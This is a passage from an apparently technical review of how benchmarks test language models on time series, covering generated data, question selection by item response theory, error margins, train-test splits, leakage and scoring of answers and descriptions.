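Yin and colleagues draw the weights of trend, cycle and noise from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which makes every mixture equally likely. The trend therefore gets less than a tenth of the total weight in 19% of series. A question about the direction of the trend may be very hard for those series and easy for others. Since the program logs the exact weights and other parameters, a researcher can later plot accuracy against the weight of the trend, which would be impossible with only the label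 "has a trend".

The log does not contain the answers to some questions about where in a series something happens, so people had to mark them by hand. A trend built from random steps, for example, has no parameter for when a rise begins. A fixed team of ten specialists also reviewed the benchmark, including its parts based on recorded data. Their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

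Yin and colleagues criticise *TimeSeriesExam* for using simple base patterns and recording qualitative labels instead of numbers. The first criticism is only partly fair, since *TimeSeriesExam* also includes random walks and autoregressive processes and can multiply patterns, which the published formulas for Base do not do. One of its question templates is about the numerical slope of a linear trend. But a log of all the parameters is more useful than a number in one question, because anyone can use the log to write new questions about the same series.

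### Having a language model write the generator

Questions made from templates cover only what the template writers thought of. *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* instead asked GPT-4 to "imagine a scenario" that would produce a time series. Besides the caption and the Python function, GPT-4 returned five characteristics of the series and details such as the units and the time between measurements. The researchers asked for code because series that GPT-4 wrote out directly as numbers were incoherent. Each request also listed the twenty latest scenarios and asked for one as different from them as possible. The researchers removed series with several variables or with missing or infinite values, which left 8,700 scenarios. GPT-4 sorted these into ten domains, such as health and agriculture.

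This produces far more variety than 17 or even 104 templates, but the answer key is less exact. One scenario follows an employee's productivity over a year, with a dip during the holidays in November and December. The listed characteristics of that series include "there may be a positive trend". A program can't mark "may be" as true or false, so someone would have to read the Python function to find out whether it adds a trend. *TimeSeriesExam* raises the more basic objection that the correctness of such data depends on the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

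To check their data, the researchers read 50 scenarios and found no substantial mismatch between caption and series. A sample of 50 without an error is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, or roughly 500 of the 8,700 scenarios. Ten people with experience in data science also matched each series to one of four captions. They were right in 66.1% of 500 cases, compared with 25% for guessing, so most captions must contain usable information about their series. We can't tell how many of the errors came from poor captions and how many from the task itself, in which people saw a plot without axis labels.

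GPT-4 wrote 100,000 questions about single series. When the researchers gave language models these questions without the series, the models answered 78% to 93% of them correctly. The researchers concluded that the questions were useless for testing whether a model understands a series. They then had GPT-4 write questions about two series, the original and a version in which something had changed, and discarded every question that GPT-3.5 could answer without the data. This removed almost half of the new questions and left more than 130,000.

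GPT-4 still answered 51.3% of the remaining questions correctly without the series, and only 52.7% with it. The filter had removed the questions that GPT-3.5 could guess, but GPT-4 could apparently identify the right answers in text it had written itself. The researchers then added wrong options to 144 of the questions, changing only the numbers in the right answer, and GPT-4's accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to chance.

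This check takes little effort and works for templates too. If each option is right equally often and its wording doesn't depend on the answer, a model that isn't shown the series should do no better than guessing. Yin and colleagues ran the 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B on the choice questions in Base both ways. It scored 30% without the series and 35% with it, so most of its score did not come from reading the data.

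### Selecting questions that separate models

Once the questions exist, a researcher can keep all of them or select the most useful. *TimeSeriesExam* selects them with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. It uses the two-parameter version, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

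P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_i(θ_j − b_i)))

Here θ_j is the model's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a_i, determines how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

Suppose two models have abilities of −1 and 1, and a question has a difficulty of 0. If the question's discrimination is 2, the models answer correctly with probabilities of 12% and 88%, so a single answer gives a good idea of which model is better. If its discrimination is 0.5, the probabilities are 38% and 62%, and it takes many such questions to tell the models apart.

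The formula fits multiple-choice questions imperfectly because its probability of a correct answer can fall towards zero for very weak models, although guessing among four options gives 25%. Test designers often add a third parameter for guessing, which this version omits.

The exam goes through one to three rounds of selection. In each round, all candidate models answer every question, and a program estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination from their answers. It rescales both to lie between 0 and 1, adds them together, drops the 20% of questions with the lowest sums and generates new ones to replace them. The pseudo-code in the appendix gives a different rule, which compares only a question's discrimination with a cut-off taken from the questions that the best model answered correctly. The first rule favours keeping questions that no model can answer, because their difficulty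 is high, whereas the second ignores difficulty.

Selecting questions makes sense because some are unhelpful or faulty. A question that every model answers correctly costs money to run and does not help to rank them, and one that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones may contain a mistake. But the estimates depend on the set of test-takers, which here consisted of only four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-3.5 and MiniCPM. The first three took the exam twice, once with text and once with plots, which makes seven sets of answers. Seven right-or-wrong answers can form only 128 different patterns, and there is no basis in the data for rating two questions with the same pattern differently. A single lucky guess by a strong model or slip by a weak one can make a mediocre question look discriminating.

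Selection also changed the scores. Between the original questions and the third round, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro on text input rose in all five exam categories, including from 75% to 85% in pattern recognition. The accuracy of Phi-3.5 on plots fell in all five, including from 20% to 11% in pattern recognition. The models stayed the same, so the likely cause is the change in questions. The gap between these two models is therefore larger on the final exam than it would be on a random sample from the same templates.

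The larger risk concerns new models, because selecting questions this way makes a benchmark better at comparing the models used in the selection, but not necessarily any others. A question may have stayed in the exam because GPT-4o could answer it and Phi-3.5 could not, but the strongest models of late 2026 may all answer it easily. A question that all the candidate models failed in 2024 might separate today's models well, but the rule in the pseudo-code could easily have dropped it.

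The developers have since adopted a more cautious filter. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write question templates for recorded data such as heart signals and share prices. The system rejects a template if a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, scores higher on it than a stronger one, GPT-4o. It keeps templates on which both do badly, because these may be genuinely difficult. The developers argue that this filter does not bias the benchmark towards these two models.

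The new filter depends less on the current models, but it judges each template on only three questions. If a template is so hard that both models guess among four options, the weaker one will score higher about 31% of the time. The filter would therefore reject nearly a third of such templates, which it is supposed to keep. It also relies on a general ranking of vision-language models to decide which model is stronger, and that ranking may not hold for time series.

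With generated series, a researcher can instead set the difficulty by adjusting the noise level, without using any model's answers. If all models score 100%, the researcher can raise the noise level and generate a harder exam from the same templates.

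## How the data are split, and what the held-out part tests

The generator that produces the series for a test can also produce training data. A model that has trained on a series may simply remember its description, so researchers keep some series out of training. They usually divide a dataset into three parts. The model learns from the training part, and its developers use the validation part to compare versions and pick one, then the test part to evaluate the version they picked.

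Developers need the validation part because picking a version by its test score inflates that score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 200 questions each, and every version would answer 50% correctly in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 57% on average by luck alone. With recorded data, every series set aside for validation or testing is one fewer for training. A generator removes this trade-off because the developer can run it again to produce a new test set.

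Fons and colleagues generated 5,000 training, 2,000 validation and 200 test series for each of their ten datasets, or 72,000 in total. They tested five existing models using only the test series, and left the training and validation series for other researchers. The test sets are probably small because models have to answer questions about every series in them, which costs money, whereas generating more series would have cost almost nothing.

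### How precise a score from 200 series is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that could have been in it. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 questions, the formula gives a margin of ±6.9 percentage points at a score of 50% and ±4.2 points at 90%. It is less reliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. At a score of 100%, the margin is zero, which would mean complete certainty. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 98.1% to 100% for a model that gets all 200 questions right.

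Some differences in the published rankings may fall within these margins. Fons and colleagues asked models to match each series to one of four purely qualitative descriptions, and report that GPT-4 outperformed the other models on all but two of seven datasets. If each score rests on 200 series and the scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference between two scores near 50% is almost 10 points. GPT-4 led by 10 points on trends and on anomalies, just over the margin. It led by only 28% to 27% on structural breaks, and tied with another model on stationarity and fat tails. GPT-3.5's lead on seasonality, 50% to 41%, was also within the margin.

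Sampling error does not explain all of these results. All five models scored 15% or less on volatility and 10% or less on fat tails, where guessing would give 25%. The models must have systematically picked certain wrong descriptions, or some of the descriptions marked wrong were also true, and a larger test would not fix either problem.

The margins of error are wider still when researchers divide a test into smaller groups. To test for position bias, Fons and colleagues used 50 random walks for each quarter of the series, with the maximum falling in that quarter. They counted a gap of more than 10 percentage points between a model's accuracy in its best and worst quarters as position bias. But a model with a true accuracy of 50% in every quarter would show such a gap by chance about 70% of the time. The gap would have to exceed roughly 26 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

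### Comparing two models

To find out how many questions a comparison needs, Miller uses a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the difference that the researcher wants to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For two models that both score about 50% and differ by 2 points (d = 0.02), the formula gives these numbers:

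| Comparison | V | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each model gets its own random questions | 0.50 | 9,800 per model |
| Same questions; only one model is right on 25% of them | 0.25 | 4,900 |
| Same questions; only one model is right on 10% of them | 0.10 | 1,960 |

Using the same questions helps because a hard question usually lowers both scores, and this effect cancels out in the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V is often close to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50%. The middle row is therefore a realistic guide. At that value of V, 200 shared questions are enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, but not one of 2 points.

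Part of the remaining variance arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang calculates that on a test of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant if they answer different questions, and 8 points if they answer the same ones. Averaging many answers to each question reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Repeating questions can therefore be a good alternative to generating more series, but only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the variance due to which questions happen to be on the test.

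All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small language model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. The textbook formula says that the standard deviation grows by a factor of

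√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions per template and ρ measures how similar a model's results are within a template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Qiu's mathematics data, ρ was about 0.74.

ρ may be much lower for questions about time series, but even a low value matters. Base, the synthetic part of MMTS-Bench, has 700 questions from 17 templates, or about 41 per template. If ρ were 0.1, these would be as informative as about 140 independent questions. Generating 7,000 questions from the same templates would raise that number only to about 166. This correction is needed only when someone uses the score to measure how well a model understands time series in general, rather than its accuracy on those 17 templates.

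### Four ways to hold series out

Even a large test can be easy if its series closely resemble the training series. The table shows four ways to make the two differ, with an example of each.

| Split | Training series | Test series | What a high score is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draws | Slopes from 0.1 to 1 | Other random slopes from 0.1 to 1 | The model has not merely memorised individual series |
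| Out of range | Cycles of 5 to 20 steps | Cycles of 25 to 40 steps | It can handle sizes it has not met |
| New combinations | Rising lines with sine waves, falling lines with square waves | Rising lines with square waves, falling lines with sine waves | It recognises each feature separately |
| Another generator | Straight lines plus noise | Series built up from random steps | It does not depend on one program's formulas |

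Fons and colleagues' test sets consist of new draws, the weakest kind of test. Suppose 1,250 of the 5,000 training series in their trend dataset are rising straight lines. Their slopes would lie so close together that a new slope would typically differ from the nearest training slope by less than 0.0004. A model could then do well by finding the most similar training series and repeating its label.

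A model could also exploit quirks of the generator. In the published recipe, rising straight lines start above 100, while rising quadratic curves start at about 11 or lower. A model trained on these series could tell the two apart by the first value alone. It would do just as well on new series from the same generator, because they have the same quirk, but would fail on a straight line that starts at 5.

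A researcher can make new draws somewhat harder without leaving the training range, for instance by training mostly on steep slopes and testing mostly on gentle ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of neural networks that write programs, calls success on such a test "density generalisation" and success on cases entirely outside the training range "support generalisation".

Testing a model outside its training range requires some care in choosing the parameter, because some time-series language models, including *ChatTS*, which was trained only on generated series, rescale every series to run from 0 to 1. If such a model was trained on slopes up to 1, a noiseless test line with a slope of 3 becomes identical to a line with a slope of 1 after rescaling, and only the scaling numbers in the prompt differ. Cycle length is a better choice because rescaling does not change it.

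*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this kind of split for models that evaluate expressions step by step. The models trained on expressions whose working took at most 595 tokens, and the test used longer ones. Training continued until the models got at least 99% of a held-out set of short expressions right. If a model then fails on the long expressions, it isn't because it never learned the task. A test of cycle lengths needs the same check, using new series whose cycle lengths fall inside the training range.

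A well-known test of new combinations in image recognition is *CLEVR* (2016), a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. In one version, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. In the other, the two shapes swapped colours. A network trained on the first version named the colours of cubes and cylinders with 85% accuracy there and 51% after the swap. Spheres came in all eight colours in both versions, and accuracy on their colours hardly changed, so the network could still recognise colours but had also learned to associate certain colours with each shape. Later models did better; *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports an overall accuracy of 97.35% before the swap and 83.50% after it.

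The example in the table follows this design. A model that infers direction from the shape of the wave would get every test series wrong. Lines without waves could serve the same purpose as the spheres if the training data include both rising and falling ones.

Potosnak, Challu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Foundation Models*, ran a similar test on forecasting. They trained models on single sine and cosine waves and tested them on series that combine such waves. For each test series, they also built 100 approximations, from its strongest wave alone up to the sum of its 100 strongest, and counted how many of these a model's forecast beat. After training on single waves, the two best models beat at least 18% as many approximations as they did after training on the full series. So they had learned to combine waves to some extent, but far less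 well than when trained on the combinations.

Testing on a different generator is the broadest of the four tests because it changes the formulas as well as the parameter values. For example, a researcher could train a model on straight lines plus noise and test it on series from an ARIMA generator, in which each value depends on earlier values and earlier random shocks. The ARIMA generator in *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026), a study of synthetic training data for forecasting models, takes the cumulative sum of its output once or twice in 60% of cases. A long rise in one of these summed series can be a stochastic trend, which comes from accumulated random shocks and has no slope parameter.

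That also makes the result harder to interpret, because the benchmark needs a new rule for what counts as a trend. If a model's score drops, the cause may be the new rule rather than the new series. Questions about the finished series, such as where the highest value is, avoid this problem.

Researchers can combine several of these steps. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) tests small models that use a language model's internal state to estimate which numbers it would predict. It tests them on held-out series, then on whole datasets absent from training, and finally on recorded series after training only on generated ones. The small models performed slightly worse when whole datasets were left out of training, and large differences in scale made it harder to transfer what they had learned.

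All four splits depend on the researcher knowing what the model was trained on. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a cycle of 40 steps is outside the range GPT-4 was trained on. *Beyond the Training Distribution* points out that researchers cannot measure how far a test case lies from the training data without access to those data.

### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test reaches the model during training. With generated series, a trivial mistake can cause it. If the scripts for the training and test parts use the same seed and settings, the 200 test series will be exact copies of the first 200 training series. Different seeds prevent exact copies but not near-copies, such as the series with closely spaced slopes.

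Leakage can also happen when several items share a source, and it is hard to know in advance whether it will matter. The mathematics templates in Qiu's study come in three levels of difficulty, all based on the same 100 original questions. Qiu first divided the templates at random within each level. No template was in both parts, but at least 28 of the roughly 35 original questions in one part also appeared in the other, in templates of a different level. When Qiu divided the data by original question instead, the estimate of ρ hardly changed for single answers (0.73 before, 0.74 after), but it fell from 0.42 to 0.28 for a measure based on 16 attempts per problem.

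The same could easily happen with the GPT-4-written scenarios described earlier, which have about 15 questions each. With a random split of the questions, almost every test question would share its scenario with a question in the training part. Splitting the scenarios instead avoids this, because all questions about a scenario stay together.

Overlapping windows cut from one long series are another source of leakage. Potosnak and colleagues cut recorded series into windows of 1,056 steps and started a new window every 528 steps, so neighbouring windows share half their values. In each window, a model trains on the first 1,008 steps and forecasts the last 48. Those 48 steps also fall near the middle of the next window, where they are training data, so training on both windows includes the values the model is supposed to forecast. How often this happened depends on how many of the 100 windows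 the researchers kept from each dataset were neighbours.

To prevent this, a researcher can divide the long series by time before cutting it into windows. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark for programs that imitate long hourly series, has training, validation and later "out-of-time" parts, and the programs learn only from the training part. With a generator, it is even simpler to produce every series separately.

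Leakage can also happen after publication, because a test file on the web may end up in the training data of later models. Generators have an advantage here, since anyone with the code can produce a new test by changing the seed and keeping the templates and parameter ranges. If a model does much better on the published file than on the new one, it has probably memorised part of the published file. But with only 200 questions in each file, an advantage of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance.

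### Models trained on the test's generator

If a model has trained on series and descriptions from one generator, changing the seed produces test series that are new but of the same kind. The test then measures only how well the model handles new draws from that generator, even if its designers intended something harder.

This already happens with the *TimeSeriesExam* generator. *TimeBraid* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used it to make training data, as Zisling and colleagues did. Its model, which both describes and forecasts series, was first trained on 2.23 million examples, including 100,000 newly generated exam items rewritten as short descriptions. The researchers kept the actual exam questions out of training and disclose the shared generator in an appendix.

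Their results include the exam and a second test, the multiple-choice part of TemporalBench, which uses recorded series and which they classify as outside the training data:

| Model | *TimeSeriesExam* | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|
| TimeBraid, largest version | 63.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, a general language model of similar size | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.4, from OpenAI | 67.8% | 38.5% |

TimeBraid leads Qwen3-8B by 16 points on the exam but by only 4 on TemporalBench. GPT-5.4's lead over Qwen3-8B shrinks similarly, from 21 points to 6, and there is no evidence that GPT-5.4 practised on the exam's generator as TimeBraid did. TimeBraid's larger lead on the exam may therefore not be due to practice, since the two tests may simply differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. Measuring how much the practice helped would require training TimeBraid again without those 100,000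 examples and giving both versions the exam.

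## How a description is scored against the known features

A researcher can test whether a model detects the spike at step 40 of the 60-step series by asking "Is there a spike?" or by asking for a description and checking whether it mentions one. Both answers are scored against the same answer key, but the yes/no question names the feature to look for, and random guessing is right half the time. The table lists the common formats in order of increasing freedom for the model.

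| Format | Example for the 60-step series | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no detection | Is there a spike? | 50% |
| Classification | Is the trend upward, downward or flat? | 33% |
| Choice of description | Which of these four descriptions fits best? | 25% |
| Numerical answer | At which step is the spike, to within two steps? | 8% |
| Free text | Describe the series | Close to zero |

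### Yes/no questions and classification

Fons and colleagues first ask the model whether a series has a feature. If the model detects it, they ask which type it is, with definitions of the types in the prompt. They score both answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. For "yes" answers, precision is the share that are right, and recall is the share of series with the feature for which the model answers "yes".

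F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the series have a spike and a model reports one in every series, its recall is 100%, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 0.67. A model can therefore get a fairly good F1 without using the data. To account for this, researchers often calculate F1 separately for "yes" and "no" answers and average the two. In this example, the F1 for "no" is 0, so the average is 0.33.

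This makes constant answers easy to recognise. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Phi-3 all scored exactly 0.33 when Fons and colleagues asked them directly whether series were stationary, and GPT-4 is known to have kept answering "no". On Sen and colleagues' true/false questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 50.1% and an F1 of 0.334 for stock prices, the scores a model gets by giving the same answer every time.

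GPT-4's F1 was 0.94 for detecting seasonality but only 0.17 for naming its type. The taxonomy has three types, and if they are equally common in the test, a model that always names the same one scores 0.17. GPT-4 may therefore have detected seasonality but named the same type each time.

For trends, by contrast, GPT-4 scored lower on detection (0.79) than on classification (0.98). It was asked to classify a trend only after it had detected one, so the trends it missed could not lower its classification score. The gap therefore doesn't show that telling a rise from a fall is easier than noticing a trend.

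### Answers in the wrong format

A marking program looks for an expected answer such as "True" or "B". ChatTime, a time-series language model from 2024, often returned a number copied from the series instead. Sen and colleagues count such responses as wrong, which is how a model can end up far below the guessing rate:

score = share of usable answers × accuracy among usable answers

On true/false questions about stock prices, only 16.6% of ChatTime's responses were usable, and its score was 10.2%, so about 61% of its usable answers were right, somewhat better than guessing. On newborns' heart rates, 64% of its responses were usable and its score was 54.3%. That score is close to what guessing would give, but about 85% of the usable answers were right. The 85% may overstate ChatTime's ability, because it may have given usable answers mainly to the easier questions. It would help to publish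 both the share of responses that are usable and the accuracy of those responses.

Some researchers leave out results when a model gives no usable answer. Yin and colleagues found that ChatTime produced no valid outputs on their benchmark and left it out of their main results. When Fons and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about fat tails, it replied that it was only an AI model and could not perform the statistical tests, so they gave it no score for that task.

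The marking method can also affect the results. Fons and colleagues used fixed text patterns to read direct answers, but a language model to read the longer step-by-step answers. GPT-4's F1 for trend detection was 0.79 when it answered directly and 0.89 when it reasoned first. Some of that gain could come from the change in marking method.

### Numerical answers

Exact agreement is too strict for many numerical questions, since even a careful reader of a noisy series may estimate a cycle's swing as 15 when it is 16. Yin and colleagues accept any answer within 10% of the correct one. By this measure, GPT-4o answered 43% of the questions about whole series correctly when it received the numbers as text, but only 13% of those about a particular part. When it received a plot instead, it scored 31% on both. A single average would not show that the plot improved its answers about parts of a series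 but worsened those about whole series.

A percentage tolerance is stricter for some answers than for others. A 10% tolerance accepts any step from 36 to 44 for a spike at step 40, but only the exact step for a spike at step 5. For the highest value, the strictness depends on the level of the series. If the 60-step series started at 1,000 instead of 100, its maximum would be about 1,052, and a model could give any value in the series as the maximum, even the lowest, and still be within 10%. A tolerance based on the range of the series would avoid this.

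Another option is to measure the size of the errors. Fons and colleagues report the mean absolute percentage error, which averages each answer's distance from the true value, as a percentage of that value. A few very wrong answers can dominate the average. For example, GPT-3.5 found the maximum in 96% of series and Phi-3 in 87%, but GPT-3.5's average error was 33 times Phi-3's. The measure also can't be computed when the true value is zero, because it divides by that value.

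For positions, a tolerance of a fixed number of steps makes more sense than a percentage. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Time Series Explanations*, Sivalingam, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) asked models to list all the anomalies in generated series and accepted positions within two steps of the true ones. In one 100-step series with nine anomalies, Qwen3 8B listed eleven positions, including all nine correct ones. Its recall was 1, its precision 9/11 = 0.82 and its F1 0.90, although it got the number of anomalies wrong.

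A tolerance of two steps is generous for a series of 100 steps with nine anomalies. Each anomaly has five acceptable positions, so 45 of the 100 steps count as right, and a model naming steps at random would be right 45% of the time. With nine anomalies in 500 steps, it would be right only 9% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 fell from 0.41 on series of 100 steps to 0.21 on series of 500. Part of that fall may be because guesses are less likely to be right on longer series, though longer inputs are also harder to read. Qwen3 8B's F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.58, so lucky guesses can't explain its score on the longer series.

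### Choosing among descriptions

A multiple-choice question about descriptions looks like a test of whether a model understands shapes, but how hard it is depends mostly on the wrong options, called distractors. In the matching task of Fons and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on whether the options contained numbers:

| Feature | Options with numbers | Qualitative options |
|---|---|---|
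| Trend | 100% | 46% |
| Seasonality | 93% | 41% |
| Anomalies | 100% | 46% |
| Structural break | 99% | 28% |
| Volatility | 98% | 10% |
| Stationarity | 99% | 53% |
| Fat tails | 99% | 10% |

When asked directly, GPT-4 found the correct minimum and maximum of every series, so it could have matched these with the numbers in the options. It may not have needed to, because the options also give the dates. The series are 30 to 150 steps long, and if all lengths are equally likely, two series have the same length less than 1% of the time. A model could compare the first and last dates with those in the options without using the values. A cue like this, which gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure, is called a shortcut.

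GPT-4's volatility score fell from 98% to 10% when the numbers were removed, which should not have happened if it could tell clustered volatility from steady volatility. This makes it doubtful that the near-perfect scores are a sign that GPT-4 understands the nuances of both kinds of description, as Fons and colleagues interpret them.

The 10% is also a poor measure of the model's ability, because some options marked wrong may also have been true of the series. A cleaner question about volatility would leave out all numbers and offer four descriptions that differ only in whether volatility is constant, growing, clustered, or higher after losses.

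Not every model uses an available shortcut. GPT-3.5 found the minimum in 99% of series and the maximum in 96%, but chose the right description in only 63% to 74% of cases when the options contained numbers.

Yin and colleagues found similarly high scores on recorded series. GPT-5 matched series and descriptions correctly 99% of the time and GPT-4o 97%, although the distractors came from series with overlapping ranges of values. They attribute the high scores to statistical cues such as maxima and minima.

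Their experiments with small time-series language models support that explanation. The models followed the design of ChatTS, in which the prompt begins with a few summary numbers, including the minimum, maximum and length. With these numbers, a model picked the right series for a description 59% of the time. A model trained and tested without them scored 24%, but a model trained without them scored 60% when it was given them at test time. The part of the model that processes the series apparently contributed very little by itself. It was at a disadvantage, though, because ChatTS rescales each series, so a model without the summary numbers can't check a description that mentions actual values.

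Distractors can also be too obviously wrong. Sen and colleagues pick the most dissimilar ones and call the resulting scores an "upper-bound estimate" of performance. They measure dissimilarity in four ways. One compares the meaning of the descriptions, and the other three compare the series: point by point (Euclidean distance), after stretching or compressing them in time (dynamic time warping), or by the longest sequence of matching values.

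The choice matters a lot. These are the scores of three models on the same SUSHI series with the same correct descriptions:

| How the distractors differ most | GPT-4o, numbers | GPT-4o, plots | Qwen2.5-7B, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest matching sequence | 91.6% | 98.8% | 55.7% |
| Meaning of the descriptions | 80.2% | 98.1% | 63.6% |
| Dynamic time warping | 64.6% | 96.5% | 23.9% |
| Point by point | 58.3% | 95.1% | 17.8% |

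Qwen2.5-7B scores anywhere from below the guessing rate to well above it depending on which of the four kinds of distractor is used, even though someone who read only a summary of the method would describe all four as "the most dissimilar". The three models rank in the same order with every kind. Such a benchmark is therefore more useful for ranking models than for measuring how often a model is right.

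A description of one series can also be true of another that is far from it. Lines with slopes of 0.1 and 1 can be very far apart, but both rise. Sen and colleagues guard against this in SUSHI and the series from Fons and colleagues by taking distractors from a different class and subclass. They have no such safeguard for the TRUCE series, which have captions like "rises at the end".

A researcher can make a false but difficult distractor by changing one of the generator's parameters, writing the description that would follow from the new value, and offering it next to the true one. For the 60-step series, two options might be identical except that one describes a cycle that repeats every 12 steps and the other a cycle that repeats every 10, so a model has to look at the cycle to tell which is true.

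### Testing without the series

Some questions can be answered from their wording alone. Researchers can check for this by giving a model only the question and the options, without the series. If the model still does better than guessing, the text contains clues to the answer. This test showed that the questions GPT-4 wrote about generated series were largely answerable without the data.

Yin and colleagues used the same check while writing questions about recorded series. The questions mix two-option and multiple-choice items, and guessing would get 37.5% of them right. When a language model wrote the questions in a single step, accuracy without the series was about 57%. It fell to 44% when the model worked in stages, first describing the series from the numbers, plots and precomputed statistics, then writing questions with explanations, and then checking them. After experts reviewed the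 questions, accuracy was 35%.

Questions about recorded data can sometimes be answered without looking at the series. The question writer knew what each series measured, such as hourly traffic, and anyone can guess that traffic is lighter at night. Generated series without a story attached don't have this problem, but the wording can still give the answer away, for example if the true option is always the most precise one.

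A score at the guessing rate shows only that the model used for the check found no usable cue. A stronger model might find one, as GPT-4 did in the questions filtered with GPT-3.5. The check is therefore worth repeating with each new model.

Testing a model without the series also cannot detect shortcuts that use a small part of it. In Fons and colleagues' test, a model given only the first and last dates could answer nearly all the description questions with numbers. These questions would still look sound, because a model given no series would get about 25% on them. An additional check would be to supply only the dates, or only the minimum and maximum, and compare the score with the one for the full series.

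Yin and colleagues also argue that their benchmark resists shortcuts because accuracy hardly depends on the length of the series or the number of variables. This result rules out shortcuts based on those two properties, but not others, such as cues in the wording.

### Precision and recall for free text

Suppose a model describes the 60-step series like this: "The series rises, repeats every 12 steps and drops near the end." The answer key has three features: an upward trend, a 12-step cycle and a spike at step 40. Two of the model's three claims are in the key, so its precision is 2/3. It names two of the key's three features, so its recall is also 2/3. Its F1 is therefore 2/3 as well.

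Precision falls when a description includes features that the series doesn't have, and recall falls when it omits features that the series does have. If a series has three known features and one is a rise, the description "the series rises" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. The two kinds of error can have very different consequences for a user who acts on the description. An invented drop may cause needless alarm, while a missed spike may hide a real problem.

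These scores depend on how detailed the key is. The longer key given earlier for this series has six statements, including the size of the cycle's swing and the total gain of the trend. With that key, the same description has a recall of 2/6 and an F1 of 0.44. Recall is therefore comparable between two benchmarks only if their keys are similarly detailed.

Someone also has to decide what each claim means. The "drop near the end" could refer to a fall of 13, excluding noise, between steps 51 and 57, which is part of the series' regular cycle. A strict marker would call the claim false because the generator contains no separate drop, while a lenient one might accept it. A person can make these decisions for a few hundred descriptions, but researchers need a program to handle thousands.

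### Entailment models

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The series rises and repeats every 12 steps" entails "the series rises", but the reverse doesn't hold. An entailment model is a neural network trained to recognise this relation between texts. Its input doesn't include the time series, so it can check a description only against another description.

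Sen and colleagues had models write free descriptions of 340 SUSHI series, then checked whether each description entailed the stored caption and whether the caption entailed the description. The first resembles perfect recall, because the description contains everything in the caption, and the second resembles perfect precision, because the description adds nothing to it. Three people also rated descriptions on criteria such as whether the patterns and their positions were correct.

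| | GPT-4o, plots | GPT-4o, numbers | ChatTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text entails caption | 47.6% | 9.7% | 23.5% |
| Caption entails model's text | 15.3% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| Both | 14.4% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| People: patterns right | 89.1% | 36.1% | 73.8% |
| People: positions right | 75.1% | 23.4% | 54.0% |

The 14.4% and 89.1% figures for GPT-4o with plots measure different things, so the gap between them is less alarming than it looks. Two-way entailment requires the two texts to be equivalent. If a model correctly mentions a small spike that the caption leaves out, the caption no longer entails the model's text. The two-out-of-three description of the 60-step series would fail in both directions and get the same mark as nonsense.

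Entailment models also make mistakes. Sen and colleagues note that theirs is very sensitive to word choice and often rejects correct paraphrases. By two-way entailment, GPT-4o with numbers and ChatTS are practically tied, with 10 and 9 successes out of 340, although the human raters found the patterns right about twice as often for ChatTS. One-way entailment from the model's text to the caption ranks the three systems in the same order as the human ratings of patterns, so it is the more informative automatic score here.

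Counting shared words works even less well. The average overlap with the captions was 0.071 for GPT-4o with plots, 0.068 for ChatTS and 0.067 for GPT-4o with numbers.

The ICML 2026 version of the benchmark adds two checks. In one, Sen and colleagues removed captions that contain numbers, to see whether small numerical differences were causing the failures. Two-way entailment for GPT-4o with plots rose only from 14.4% to 15.8%, and they concluded that numbers matter little. The percentages are consistent with 49 successes out of 340 captions before the removal and 49 out of 311 after it, so none of the 29 captions with numbers was a success. If those captions were as easy as the rest, four or five would have succeeded. Numbers do seem to cause failures, but too few captions contain them to affect the total much.

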